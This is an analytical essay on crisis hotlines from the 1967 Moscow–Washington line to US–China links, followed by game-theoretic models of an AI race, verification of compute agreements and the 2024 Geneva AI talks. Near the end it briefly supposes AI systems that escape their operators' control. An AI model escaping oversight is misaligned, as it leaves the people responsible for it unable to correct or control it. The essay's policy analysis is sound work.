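The Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, sent the first serious message on the line on the morning that Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. Moscow supported the Arab states and Washington was Israel's most powerful friend, so the war could have drawn in both. By 10 June, Kosygin and the US president had exchanged 20 messages, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

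The exchange began awkwardly. When the American operators asked how to address Kosygin, their Soviet colleagues told them to write "Comrade", and President Lyndon Johnson's first reply did so. Dobrynin, who was at the Moscow end, later said the Russians had wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them. Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, a collection of declassified documents, includes this account in the recollections of Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow.

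Simon and Simon doubt that Kosygin's first message was a real attempt to stop the war. It was vague, showed no urgency, and mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. They suspect that the Soviet leadership had drafted it before the war began and was stalling. Neither side had used the line in the three weeks before the war, when it might have helped most.

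The best use of the line came on 8 June. Israeli forces had attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American ship off the Egyptian coast, and American carriers had sent aircraft towards it. Soviet observers might easily have concluded that the United States was joining the war. Johnson told Kosygin what had happened, said the aircraft were only going to investigate, and asked him to tell the right people. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president. Thompson thought the exchange made a big impression on the Russians.

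Johnson's reassurance wasn't entirely accurate. The documents show that the fleet had sent armed aircraft with permission to destroy whoever was attacking the ship. It had recalled them about 37 minutes before Johnson's message went out, so the inaccuracy no longer mattered much. But a rival can receive a reassurance about intentions within minutes and still be unable to check it.

Other claims were easier to check, such as the accusation in Soviet newspapers that the United States had taken part in the air attacks on Egypt. American diplomats had complained with little effect, but on 6 June Johnson complained over the line and told Kosygin, "you know where our carriers are". Moscow asked the crews of its own ships in the Mediterranean, who had seen no American aircraft in the fighting, and Soviet newspapers dropped the accusation. Kosygin never told Johnson about the inquiry, so American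 officials kept trying to refute the charge. Seven Arab countries broke off relations with Washington over the same accusation.

The line was much less useful for bargaining. On 6 June, Johnson proposed a ceasefire with a troop withdrawal, and Kosygin took more than eight hours to reply. Meanwhile the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, whose instructions reached him more slowly, accepted a ceasefire without a withdrawal. Thompson said the Americans would probably have agreed to a withdrawal. The Soviet Union may have got worse terms because its leaders could reach the White House more easily than their own delegation in New York.

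### The threat of 10 June

On the last day of the war, Kosygin used the line to threaten that the Soviet Union would take the necessary action, "including military", if Israel did not stop within hours. Thompson checked the Russian text to make sure that it contained those words. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, remembered people in the room speaking more quietly than at any other such meeting he had attended.

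Johnson decided not to respond with a threat. He replied that Israel had promised to stop firing and now said it had done so. Kosygin answered five minutes later that this was untrue and that Israeli forces were advancing on Damascus. During the exchange, Johnson also approved a suggestion to turn the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean. Helms expected Soviet submarines to report the movement to Moscow at once, so Johnson could show resolve without sending a written ultimatum.

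The Office of the Historian's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* records six messages sent in 3 hours and 10 minutes. Tension eased when a televised UN Security Council session made clear that Israel regarded the ceasefire as in effect.

It is hard to say how much the line contributed to the outcome on 10 June. The night before Kosygin's threat, the Americans had pressed Israel to stop, and they pressed its ambassador again during the exchange. Israel had taken most of the ground it wanted by then. The line did allow Johnson to answer within the hour and to ask for Soviet help with Syria, where the United States no longer had an embassy. But it also carried the threat that had caused the alarm. Simon and Simon conclude that the evidence only partly supports Johnson's later claim that the exchanges had eased tension, and they attribute the outcome mainly to the level-headed reaction of American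 decision-makers.

The two governments evidently thought the line was worth keeping. Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes during the Cold War in which one of the governments used it.

### Rules for warships

The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea dealt with a more ordinary danger. American and Soviet ships and aircraft routinely harassed each other, and Bogart's review of naval historian David Winkler's *Incidents at Sea* says the confrontations often ended in collisions. The United States proposed talks in 1968 after several collisions and unsafe flights, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and the two governments signed the agreement in Moscow four years later.

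Under the agreement, captains had to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their intentions and refrain from mock attacks. These rules applied before anyone needed to telephone a capital. The navies handled complaints through their naval attachés, and officers from both sides met every year to review incidents.

Incidents became much rarer and less severe, according to a review of Winkler's work published by Air University, the US Air Force's college. The agreement may not be the only cause, because the two sides signed it during a Nixon-Brezhnev summit, when relations were generally improving. Later events suggest that the rules had some effect. They applied on the high seas, and the best-known clash of the following years took place in waters they did not clearly cover. In 1988, two American warships sailed close to the Crimean coast to assert a right of passage, and Soviet ships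 rammed both.

The yearly meetings also outlasted the Cold War. In 2016, Russian aircraft flew dangerously close to an American destroyer and a reconnaissance aircraft, but *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) still described such events as rare hiccups in a 44-year-old accord. The goodwill did not last as well. The two delegations drank vodka together at the fortieth anniversary in 2012, but Winkler expected no toasts at the fiftieth, which fell three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine (*We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, 2022).

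However, the Wuhan University historian Yuan Zhang argues in the summary of a talk at the Wilson Center, an American research institute, that the agreement did not ease tension between the two countries and merely changed the form of their confrontation. He may well be right about tension, but the agreement was only meant to keep ships from colliding, and a change in form that does that is still worth having.

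### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India and Pakistan have a hotline between their directors general of military operations, the generals who run each army's daily operations. Their staffs normally speak every week, mostly about firing along the line that divides Kashmir.

On 7 May 2025, India bombed sites in Pakistan that it said belonged to terrorist groups, two weeks after gunmen had murdered 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India's director, Rajiv Ghai, said that he tried to explain the strikes to his counterpart and that Pakistan brusquely turned him down and warned of a severe response. The two countries fought for three more days with missiles, drones and artillery.

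On 10 May, Pakistan's director, Kashif Abdullah, called Ghai. India's foreign secretary said that the call came at 3.35 p.m. Indian time and that the two generals agreed to stop all fighting on land, at sea and in the air from 5 p.m. Each side accused the other of violations that evening, but the ceasefire held, and the generals spoke again two days later.

The same two officers had the same line on both days, but it helped only on the second. By then each government could claim to have hit back hard enough. Players in the trucking game also gained more from talking after a deadlock than before one. The United States, which had been calling both governments, said it had brokered the ceasefire. India denied this, and the two armies still disagree about which asked for it first.

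The political decision to stop fighting most likely came from elsewhere. The line then gave the two armies an exact time to stop firing and a known person to complain to when somebody fired late, which politicians could not easily have done.

### Calls that Beijing did not take

The United States and China have had a telephone link between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reviews how these links have worked. Beijing has rarely used them in a crisis and usually suspends contact instead.

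On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft landed on the Chinese island of Hainan with 24 people on board. The Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador's call. The defence link did not exist yet, so this was a failure of ordinary diplomacy more than of a crisis line. China released the crew after 11 days, once diplomats had agreed on a letter in which the United States said it was very sorry. The delay in answering surely made the first hours more dangerous, but nobody has shown that it changed the outcome.

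By February 2023, the United States and China had an emergency line. After the US military shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China chose not to answer, and its defence ministry later explained that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. The National Interest's *Hotline Diplomacy is No Cold War Relic* describes telephones ringing in empty rooms for several hours, which wrongly suggests that nobody was there to answer.

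The defence link worked better in the autumn of 2020, when Chinese officers feared that Trump might attack China before the American election. Unofficial contacts, including meetings between retired officers, helped alert Washington to this fear. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, then reportedly promised his Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead if an attack was coming. No attack was planned, so his promise could only have prevented a Chinese overreaction, which may never have been likely.

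China had more reason to talk in 2020, when it was afraid and wanted information. In 2023, it was embarrassed, the United States had already shot down the balloon, and Wei had little to gain from listening to Austin. Successful calls are therefore subject to the same selection effect as other talks, since governments answer when they already want to avoid trouble.

### "Seatbelts for speeders"

China has a more principled objection to such lines. It argues that if the United States knows it can avoid a collision by talking, it will send more ships and aircraft close to China's coast, just as a driver with a seatbelt may drive faster. It also argues that an agreed procedure for close encounters implies that the encounters are legitimate.

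A hypothetical calculation illustrates the first part of this objection. Suppose that the United States flies 100 patrols a year near China, that one patrol in 100 ends in a collision, and that one collision in ten leads to fighting. Fighting would then break out about once every ten years. If a crisis line halved the chance that a collision leads to fighting, fighting would break out about once every 20 years. The United States would have to double its patrols to cancel that benefit.

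There is no good evidence that emergency lines embolden anyone to that extent. The American ships off Crimea in 1988 took a risk while the 1972 agreement was in force, as part of a programme of challenging maritime claims. Nothing suggests that they relied on the agreement to protect them.

However, Beijing objects to the patrols themselves. If an emergency line led to more patrols, China could consider itself worse off even if fighting became less likely and the extra patrols harmed nobody. American officials regard the patrols as lawful and intend to fly them with or without a line, so for them a line only makes the patrols safer. The two governments could therefore agree about how well a line works and still disagree about whether to have one.

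Freeman and McFarland add that some Chinese strategists see a crisis as an opportunity to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick reassuring call would waste. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that China, as the weaker military power, cannot safely be as open as the United States. But Ruhl points out that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, has praised the 1972 agreement as a model for managing the rivalry.

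The American reply relies mostly on history. In 1950, Washington received indirect warnings that China would enter the Korean War and did not ask Beijing whether to take them seriously, with disastrous results. By contrast, people who used the Moscow line thought well of it, and Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, called it invaluable in major crises. The Korean example is weaker than it looks, because American leaders heard the warnings and did not believe them, and they might not have believed another one sent over a faster line.

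### Who may answer, and how often they practise

An emergency line works only as fast as someone with authority can reply. Kosygin and Johnson could each decide within the hour because they had their advisers around them. In the Chinese system, according to Freeman and McFarland, nobody wants to speak to the Americans until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days. A junior officer who talks to a foreign government on his own initiative also risks being accused of acting under foreign influence.

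Ruhl has suggested a text line with a button that acknowledges a message without answering it. A duty officer could confirm that Beijing had read the warning, while the leaders took as long as they needed to reply. Austin still would not have had his conversation, but he would have known that his message had arrived.

Regular contact also helps. The Indian and Pakistani generals already knew each other, and the American and Soviet navies met every year even when nothing had gone wrong. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, think that Washington and Beijing can sustain this kind of contact when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. Their model is a maritime agreement that the two militaries signed in 1998.

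China has tended to do the opposite, suspending routine contacts during a crisis and negotiating new lines afterwards to repair relations. The talks on the presidential link, for instance, followed the confrontation over Taiwan in 1996. In September 2026, Beijing and Washington agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces and to set up a channel for AI incidents, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree* (2026). Judging by China's past behavior, these agreements are better evidence that relations have improved than that anyone will answer in the next emergency.

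### When nobody answers

An agreed line can also make silence more alarming, because a caller who gets no reply knows or fears that the other side has chosen not to respond, when otherwise the message might just have been lost.

Suppose that a Chinese ship rams an American one, and Washington thinks there is a 10% chance that Beijing ordered it. If Beijing ignores 10% of calls after accidents but 70% after deliberate attacks, an unanswered call should raise Washington's estimate to about 44%. But if Beijing ignores 80% of calls after accidents and 90% after attacks, an unanswered call should raise the estimate only to about 11%.

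Because China has often ignored calls, each new silence is less frightening to anyone who knows that record. Silence is most dangerous when a line has started to work, or when an official new to the job mistakes an ordinary Chinese delay for a sign that an attack is coming.

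## Why a race for frontier AI makes words harder to believe

When a government hears over a crisis line that a collision was an accident, it can often check within hours. A promise not to race for frontier AI is much harder to check, because it concerns years of work done mostly inside buildings the rival cannot enter. Economists and political scientists have used simple mathematical models to study when rivals should believe each other. The models leave out most of diplomacy, but they help explain why two governments that both want restraint may race anyway.

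### Two states, two choices

Suppose two states each choose between racing and restraint, which might mean training no AI system above an agreed size. Each has to choose before it knows the other's choice. This table shows how much each outcome is worth to a state that would like both sides to hold back.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 2 |

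This state does best when both restrain, so it has no wish to cheat, but it may still race because it doubts its rival. If it thinks the rival will restrain with probability *p*, restraint yields 4*p* on average and racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is at least as good as racing only if *p* is 2/3 or more.

If falling behind would be a catastrophe, the 0 becomes −8. Restraint is then worth 4*p* − 8(1 − *p*), and the state will choose it only if *p* is at least 10/11, or about 91%. The state still wants mutual restraint and trusts its rival as much as before. But if it is 80% confident in its rival, it will now race, whereas it would have shown restraint when the payoff was 0.

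### Why a promise changes nothing

A rival can respond by promising restraint, but the promise is cheap talk, meaning that the rival gives up nothing by making it and is not bound by it.

Suppose the rival might be a committed racer, a state that gets 5 points if it races alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. It does better by racing whatever the other side does. It also gains 3 points if it persuades the other side to hold back while it races, so it will promise restraint as readily as a sincere state. If both kinds of state always make the promise, a listener learns nothing from it. A listener who thought there was a 50% chance of restraint before the promise should still think so afterwards.

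The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that states may fight even when a settlement would leave both better off. One reason is that each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Another is the commitment problem, in which a state cannot bind itself to keep a bargain it may later want to break. Both problems apply to AI. A government may exaggerate its restraint, or it may promise restraint sincerely and change its mind after a breakthrough makes racing more attractive. Better information about its present intentions would help only with the first problem.

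Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, shows that words alone can still change what a state believes about an adversary's intentions. States that feel threatened may build arms, find new allies or strike first, so a government has a reason not to make threats it doesn't mean. A state committed to racing has no similar reason to avoid friendly promises. With words alone, a state may therefore find it easier to convince a rival that it is hostile than that it is friendly.

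In laboratory experiments, people often keep promises they could profit from breaking, and Agranov's *Communication in Games* finds that talk is highly effective at helping two players coordinate when both gain equally. But those players could see each other's payoffs, so they didn't have to wonder whether they were facing a rival committed to racing.

### Signals that cost something

A costly signal is an act that a sincere party would take more readily than an insincere one. For example, a state might postpone a large training run for three months and let foreign observers confirm the delay. A state committed to racing would be less willing to do this, because it wants to use those months to get ahead.

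Suppose 90% of restrainers would send this signal, and 30% of racers would send it to deceive. Out of 100 possible rivals, half of each kind, 45 restrainers and 15 racers would send it. An observer who sees the signal should raise their estimate of the chance of restraint from 50% to 75%. The other 5 restrainers and 35 racers would not send it, so an observer who sees no signal should lower the estimate to 12.5%.

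| Estimate beforehand | If the signal appears | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 87.5% | 25% |
| 90% | 96% | 56% |

An estimate of 75% is enough for restraint at the original stakes but not at the higher stakes, even though the signal is just as informative. A second, independent signal of the same quality would raise the estimate to 90%, just short of the required 10/11. When falling behind would be a catastrophe, a state would be persuaded by one such signal only if it already thought its rival's restraint at least about 77% likely.

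The middle row shows that proposing a public test of good faith can end restraint that would otherwise have held, which is a problem for advocates of confidence-building. A state that thinks its rival is 70% likely to show restraint would do the same at the original stakes if nobody had mentioned a signal. But if it expects a signal and none appears, its estimate drops to 25% and it races. One sincere rival in ten fails to send the signal, perhaps because its legislature objects or a company refuses to cooperate.

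These calculations also assume that both sides agree on what the signal means. If a hostile observer thinks 80% of racers would send it as a trick, seeing it raises the observer's estimate that the sender is not racing only from 50% to 53%. Hostility, and not just high stakes, could therefore make dialogue less effective.

The burden a signal imposes, and on whom, also matters. Slantchev (2004) points out that a state pays for military mobilisation whether or not war comes, but that mobilising also makes victory more likely if it does. Building a huge data centre is similar, since the expense shows determination and the data centre helps its owner win the race. Showing restraint is harder, because a state has to give up some of its ability to compete.

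### How a small fear spreads

A state that wants restraint may still race because it doubts that the other side will hold back, and the other side may know this. The model so far leaves out this possibility because it treats wanting restraint and practising it as the same thing.

Suppose states differ in how much they would suffer by holding back alone, and each knows this about itself but not about its rival. The shares here are invented.

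| Share of states | Value of restraining alone | Chance of rival's restraint it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Irrelevant: always races | None is enough |
| 5% | −22 | 96% |
| 10% | −8 | 91% |
| 20% | −3 | 83% |
| 60% | 0 | 67% |

Since 5% of states always race, no state can put the chance of restraint above 95%. States that require a 96% chance therefore race, which lowers the chance to 90%. That is too low for states that require 91%, and once they race, the chance falls to 80%. The next group then races, which lowers it to 60%. Even the most relaxed group requires 67%, so every state races, although 95% of them would have preferred mutual restraint.

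Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, proved that every government can be drawn into an arms race even if only an arbitrarily small proportion would arm regardless of what others do. In their game, governments differ in how costly they find new weapons. The arms race spreads to all of them if, for every level of cost, enough governments have costs at or below that level. If costs are spread evenly over the model's range, an arms race is certain.

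The cascade stops if too few states lie between the committed racers and the peaceful majority. In the table, moving the 10% of states that require a 91% chance of restraint into the most relaxed group would be enough to stop it. The chance of restraint would then settle at 90%. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the cascade also doesn't start if everyone knows one side's true preferences.

Andrew Kydd had reached a more optimistic conclusion in 1997. As Baliga and Sjöström describe it, his model included only greedy states, which want war, and security seekers, which want peace. If greedy states are rare enough, security seekers have no reason to arm, because there are no intermediate types through which fear could spread. Kydd also considered what states learn from each other's early decisions about arming. A state can reassure others that it is not greedy by arming less than a greedy state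 would dare to.

### When talk stops an arms race

Baliga and Sjöström then let the two governments talk before deciding whether to arm. They found an equilibrium in which talk helps, even though messages would be worthless if every government said whatever was most likely to keep its rival unarmed.

Each government announces that it is either a dove or a hawk. Committed racers say they are doves, hoping to arm while their rival does not. Ordinary peaceful governments also say they are doves, truthfully. The governments in between, which mainly want to match their rival, say they are hawks. If both sides say "hawk", neither arms, because each knows that the other is not a committed racer. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both arm. If both say "dove", the peaceful ones don't arm, accepting the risk that their rival is a committed racer.

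This works because the in-between governments have identified themselves. Fear spread through them, and among the remaining doves the cascade has too few steps to continue. If committed racers are rare enough, talking reduces the probability of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

The result requires the advantage of arming alone to be very small. When that advantage is large, even a government that would settle for restraint is tempted to claim peaceful intentions and then arm. Baliga and Sjöström say that talking beforehand is no use if a government would rather arm even when it expects its rival not to. Many people expect being alone at the frontier of AI to bring a large advantage, so this hopeful result may be a poor guide to an AI race.

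The types are hard to tell apart in practice. In 1912 Britain tried to avoid a battleship race through friendly talks, and Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for the following year. Germany took a hawkish line and the race went ahead. In 1935 the German government was more accommodating and agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of Britain's. Hitler had no intention of keeping the agreement, and Joseph Goebbels later boasted that the Western powers had let Germany slip through the "risky zone" while it rearmed. Ronald Reagan, by contrast, called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983 and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. Harsh words before a negotiation are therefore weak evidence that it will fail.

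### When talk provokes one

*The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, a later article by Baliga and Sjöström, adds an extremist who knows how one government really feels and can act only by making a public statement. Neither government can safely ignore him, even though everyone knows that he wants his own side to be aggressive.

Suppose the extremist sees that his government is wavering and makes a provocative statement. The rival expects the government to turn hawkish and prepares for it, and the government, foreseeing those preparations, does turn hawkish. When he says nothing, the rival infers that the government isn't wavering, which also makes the rival more aggressive. Both governments would be better off without him, even if they are hawkish. The paper's example is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped to start the second Palestinian uprising and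 derail peace talks.

A hawkish extremist has influence only if each side's aggression makes the other more aggressive, rather than making it back down. An AI race is probably closer to the first case, since neither government is likely to slow down because its rival speeds up. If so, a legislator or the head of an AI company could do real damage with a hostile statement during talks, even if everyone understood his motives.

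### Telling a mediator instead of the rival

Direct talk is also difficult because a side that admits weakness invites its rival to demand more. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) ask when a confidential mediator can do better than direct talk. In their model, two sides dispute a prize, and each is secretly either strong or weak. War destroys part of the prize, and a strong side that fights a weak one expects to win most of what remains.

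The mediator hears from each side privately and then proposes a division. She sometimes proposes an equal split even when one side is strong and the other weak. A strong side that receives this offer can't tell whether its opponent is weak, so it accepts half, though it would have demanded more if it had known its opponent was weak. This makes it less risky for a weak side to tell the mediator the truth.

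How much this helps depends on how destructive war would be. The next table shows solutions to their equations for a case in which each side has a 25% chance of being strong, and a strong side that fights a weak one expects to get 80% of what is left afterward. The last column shows the results when both sides tell each other the truth directly.

| Share of the prize that war destroys | Chance of war with a mediator | Chance of war with direct talk |
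|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 36% |
| 20% | 22% | 22% |
| 30% | 1.6% | 5.4% |
| 35% | 0 | 0 |

When the losses from war would be small, a strong side is so tempted to fight that confidentiality adds nothing. When the losses would be 30%, the mediator removes about two thirds of the remaining risk. At 35%, even a strong side would rather accept half than fight, so nobody needs to reveal anything.

War becomes less likely as it becomes more destructive, with or without a mediator. There is therefore little support here for the popular claim that talk fails in intense conflicts, at least if intensity means the harm fighting would do. The case for using a mediator is strongest when war would be destructive but a strong side might still choose it.

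The mediator doesn't need to check what either side tells her, because the scheme gives neither side a reason to lie. She must sometimes quit when both sides claim to be strong, even though war will follow, because otherwise weak sides would claim to be strong too. Hörner and colleagues acknowledge that a mediator who can't commit to quitting may be no more effective than direct talk. They also note that other researchers found no advantage for confidential mediation when the sides were hiding how much war would cost them rather than how likely they were to win.

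Governments could use such a mediator to settle a dispute over chips, for example, without revealing whose AI was better. But the mediator seems unlikely to walk away from the United States and China if she thought a catastrophe would follow.

### Knowing how close the rival is

A well-known model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman suggests that openness about each side's progress may not solve the problems secrecy causes. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The danger tends to rise as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a team that discovers a rival just behind it has a strong reason to cut corners. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager have also studied how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects spending on safety.

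The two-state model shows why the answer depends on what the states learn. Suppose they learn that they are level, and each concludes that a sprint could decide the race. If this raises the value of racing alone from 3 to 3.9, the trust required for restraint rises from 67% to 95%. Suppose instead that one state learns its rival is years behind. Restraining alone is then less dangerous for that state, and if its value rises from 0 to 1, the trust the state needs falls from 67% to 50%.

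However, the same news may alarm the other side. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players took less care when they fell behind, so a frank exchange about progress could calm the leading state but frighten the one behind.

Knowing whether a rival has stopped is different from knowing how far it has got. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms developing a technology, where the risk of a shared disaster grows as long as either continues. They think the model may also apply to the United States and China. Stopping is permanent, and each firm would rather stop if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither develops its technology past a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stops first could wait a long time for its rival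 to notice and follow.

Fudenberg and Koh then allow for the possibility that the rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. In that case, faster news of whether a rival has stopped can do harm. In one of their examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other would ever stop, but racing is so dangerous that even this chance can be enough to make stopping worthwhile. When news of a stop travels slowly, the two can still stop together on an agreed date. When it travels faster, each prefers to keep going and see whether the other has really stopped, so both race to disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news travels faster still, arriving within roughly half the average time racing would take to end in disaster.

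A little monitoring may therefore be worse than none. This result depends on particular numbers in a stylised game and is not a forecast, but it gives negotiators reason to doubt that every increase in transparency is progress.

### Inspections as signals

Verification, or checking that each side follows the rules, can provide credible signals that promises cannot. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can verify compliance.

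In the two-state model, verification gives a state information about its rival. Quick detection also limits the harm from misplaced trust, because the state can start racing again before it falls far behind. Suppose early detection reduces the loss from restraining alone from −8 to −1. The required trust then falls from 91% to 75%, which matches the estimate produced by the earlier signal. In this example, restraint requires both better information and early detection.

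If cheating can't be detected early, inspections have to be very accurate. For a passed inspection to raise the estimated chance that a state is honest from 50% to 91%, an honest state must be ten times as likely to pass as a cheating one. If honest states pass 95% of the time, cheating states must pass less than 10% of the time.

Current methods probably can't guarantee this. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, interviewed 18 experts and identified six largely independent ways to check how a country uses thousands of AI chips over several months. One relies on security features inside the chips. Two use external devices to record the data passing between chips or measurements such as electricity use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. States could use whistleblowers and interviews fairly soon,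 though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. Engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the technical methods.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says ordinary inspections of data centres are already possible, but they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors also have to know where the data centres are. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that facilities nobody tries to hide are mostly detectable down to the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s, a powerful Nvidia AI chip. If a government does try to hide them, outsiders can't rule out secret facilities equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. That is larger than the scale Baker and colleagues hope to police, so a government could cheat at a secret site and still pass every inspection of its declared ones.

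Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a lasting halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well as computing power, because progress in one can make up for limits on another. A better algorithm can fit on a memory stick, so it is much harder to find than a data centre.

A state that refuses inspections may be planning to cheat, or it may have an honest reason, such as fear of spies. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington asked for seven. The two governments had other disagreements, but the gap mattered, and the treaty they signed that summer left underground tests legal.

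Cryptography may make this choice easier. An article in Lawfare describes how a state could run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to a rival without revealing the data. Refusing would then look more suspicious, since an honest state would have less to lose by agreeing. The method proves only that the state ran the agreed program on the data it declared, so someone would still have to look for undeclared computers.

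This suggests a modest but useful role for dialogue. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt dangerous AI development. The agreement would rely on verification because the parties don't trust each other. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the two countries' AI dialogue to prepare verification measures. Officials can work on an inspection procedure without believing each other's promises, and the procedure may later give them better reasons to believe each other.

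### Does the winner take everything?

Much of the pessimism about AI races comes from assuming that whoever finishes first gets everything. In the two-state model, this would raise the value of racing alone from 3 to more than 4, the value of mutual restraint. A state would then race even if it were certain that its rival would show restraint, so no signal that builds trust could help.

A country that comes second in the race might copy the winner's methods, buy access to its systems or catch up a year later. Officials who talk about winning may believe that the loser could not recover, but this is an assumption. If a country could recover from coming second, holding back alone would be less dangerous, so a state would need less trust in its rivals to risk it.

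In the model, raising the stakes made falling behind worse, and so made restraint harder, but the shared danger matters at least as much. Suppose that a race between both sides would be a catastrophe, worth 0 to each, which is no better than restraining while the other races. A state should then restrain if it sees any chance that its rival will too, because if the rival races, the state does equally badly whether it races or restrains.

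In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar conclusion using a model without a single winner. Two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Each firm earns more when its own AI improves and less when its rival's does. If the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

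If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome for two firms. At intermediate levels, they may either race or stay within the limits of safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. If the risk is high enough, only staying within those limits is stable. Patience and faster safety research also favour restraint, although even very fast safety research doesn't rule out a race. A firm that can hide its most advanced systems for some time has more reason to abandon restraint, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

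Talk could make the most difference at intermediate risk, where each side's expectations decide the outcome. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know how dangerous the technology is. Governments may disagree about the danger, and one that thinks it is small will race while the other sees strong reasons to stop. Evidence about the danger is easier to share than evidence about intentions, because the listener can sometimes test it. If American researchers told their Chinese counterparts that a certain kind of system tends to escape its operators' control, the Chinese researchers could test this themselves.

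## The Geneva talks of 2024 and the statement on nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their governments' first talks on the dangers of AI, but achieved almost nothing. Six months later, in Peru, their presidents agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons. The two governments had the same dispute over chips both times, so comparing the meetings gives some idea of what made agreement possible.

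### What the presidents agreed at Woodside

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping authorised the talks when they met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Their governments described the decision differently. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the talks were meant to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists "government talks on AI" among several kinds of dialogue and cooperation, without mentioning risk. It also records Xi's complaint that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions seriously hurt China's legitimate interests.

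American officials preparing for the talks could reasonably expect to discuss safety, while Chinese officials could as reasonably expect to discuss AI in general, including the chips China was not allowed to buy. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, called the agreement modest and noted that the leaders had not made clear what form the discussions would take or what they would cover.

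### The day in Geneva

The foreign ministers settled on the meeting in April 2024. Shortly before the talks, American officials told reporters to expect an exchange of views and no concrete announcements (NY1, *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence as officials express concerns*, 2024). One official said the talks would not promote joint research and that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation" (Martina and Hunnicutt, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*). Beijing's announcement listed the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern" (Xinhua, *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI*, 2024), and the last item left room for the policies that Washington had just refused to negotiate.

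The Japan Times (2024) reports that each side sent about nine officials. The table draws on the two governments' summaries, the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) and a Chinese foreign ministry post translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Tarun Chhabra (National Security Council) and Seth Center (State Department) | Yang Tao (head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania) |
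| Agencies | White House, State, Commerce | Foreign affairs, science, economic planning, industry, cyberspace, and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office |
| Main points | Safe and trustworthy systems; misuse of AI, including by China | Beneficial and fair AI; a leading role for the United Nations; American restrictions |

Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss AI risk* (2024) described the officials leading the American side as mid-tier. Neither summary lists a defence ministry.

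Two years after the talks, four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the American delegation had arrived with high hopes, which is surprising given what officials had been telling the press. The attendees said the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls.

The Chinese summary describes a calmer meeting, in which both sides presented their views on the risks and what they were doing about them, and both recognised that AI brings dangers as well as opportunities. It gives no hint that the Chinese delegates found the American worries far-fetched, but it confirms that they took a "stern stance" on American restrictions. The two accounts are compatible, since a diplomatic summary would be unlikely to mention that one side had been dismissive, and disappointed negotiators may remember the dismissive moments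 best. It is unclear how much of the day the delegates spent discussing chips.

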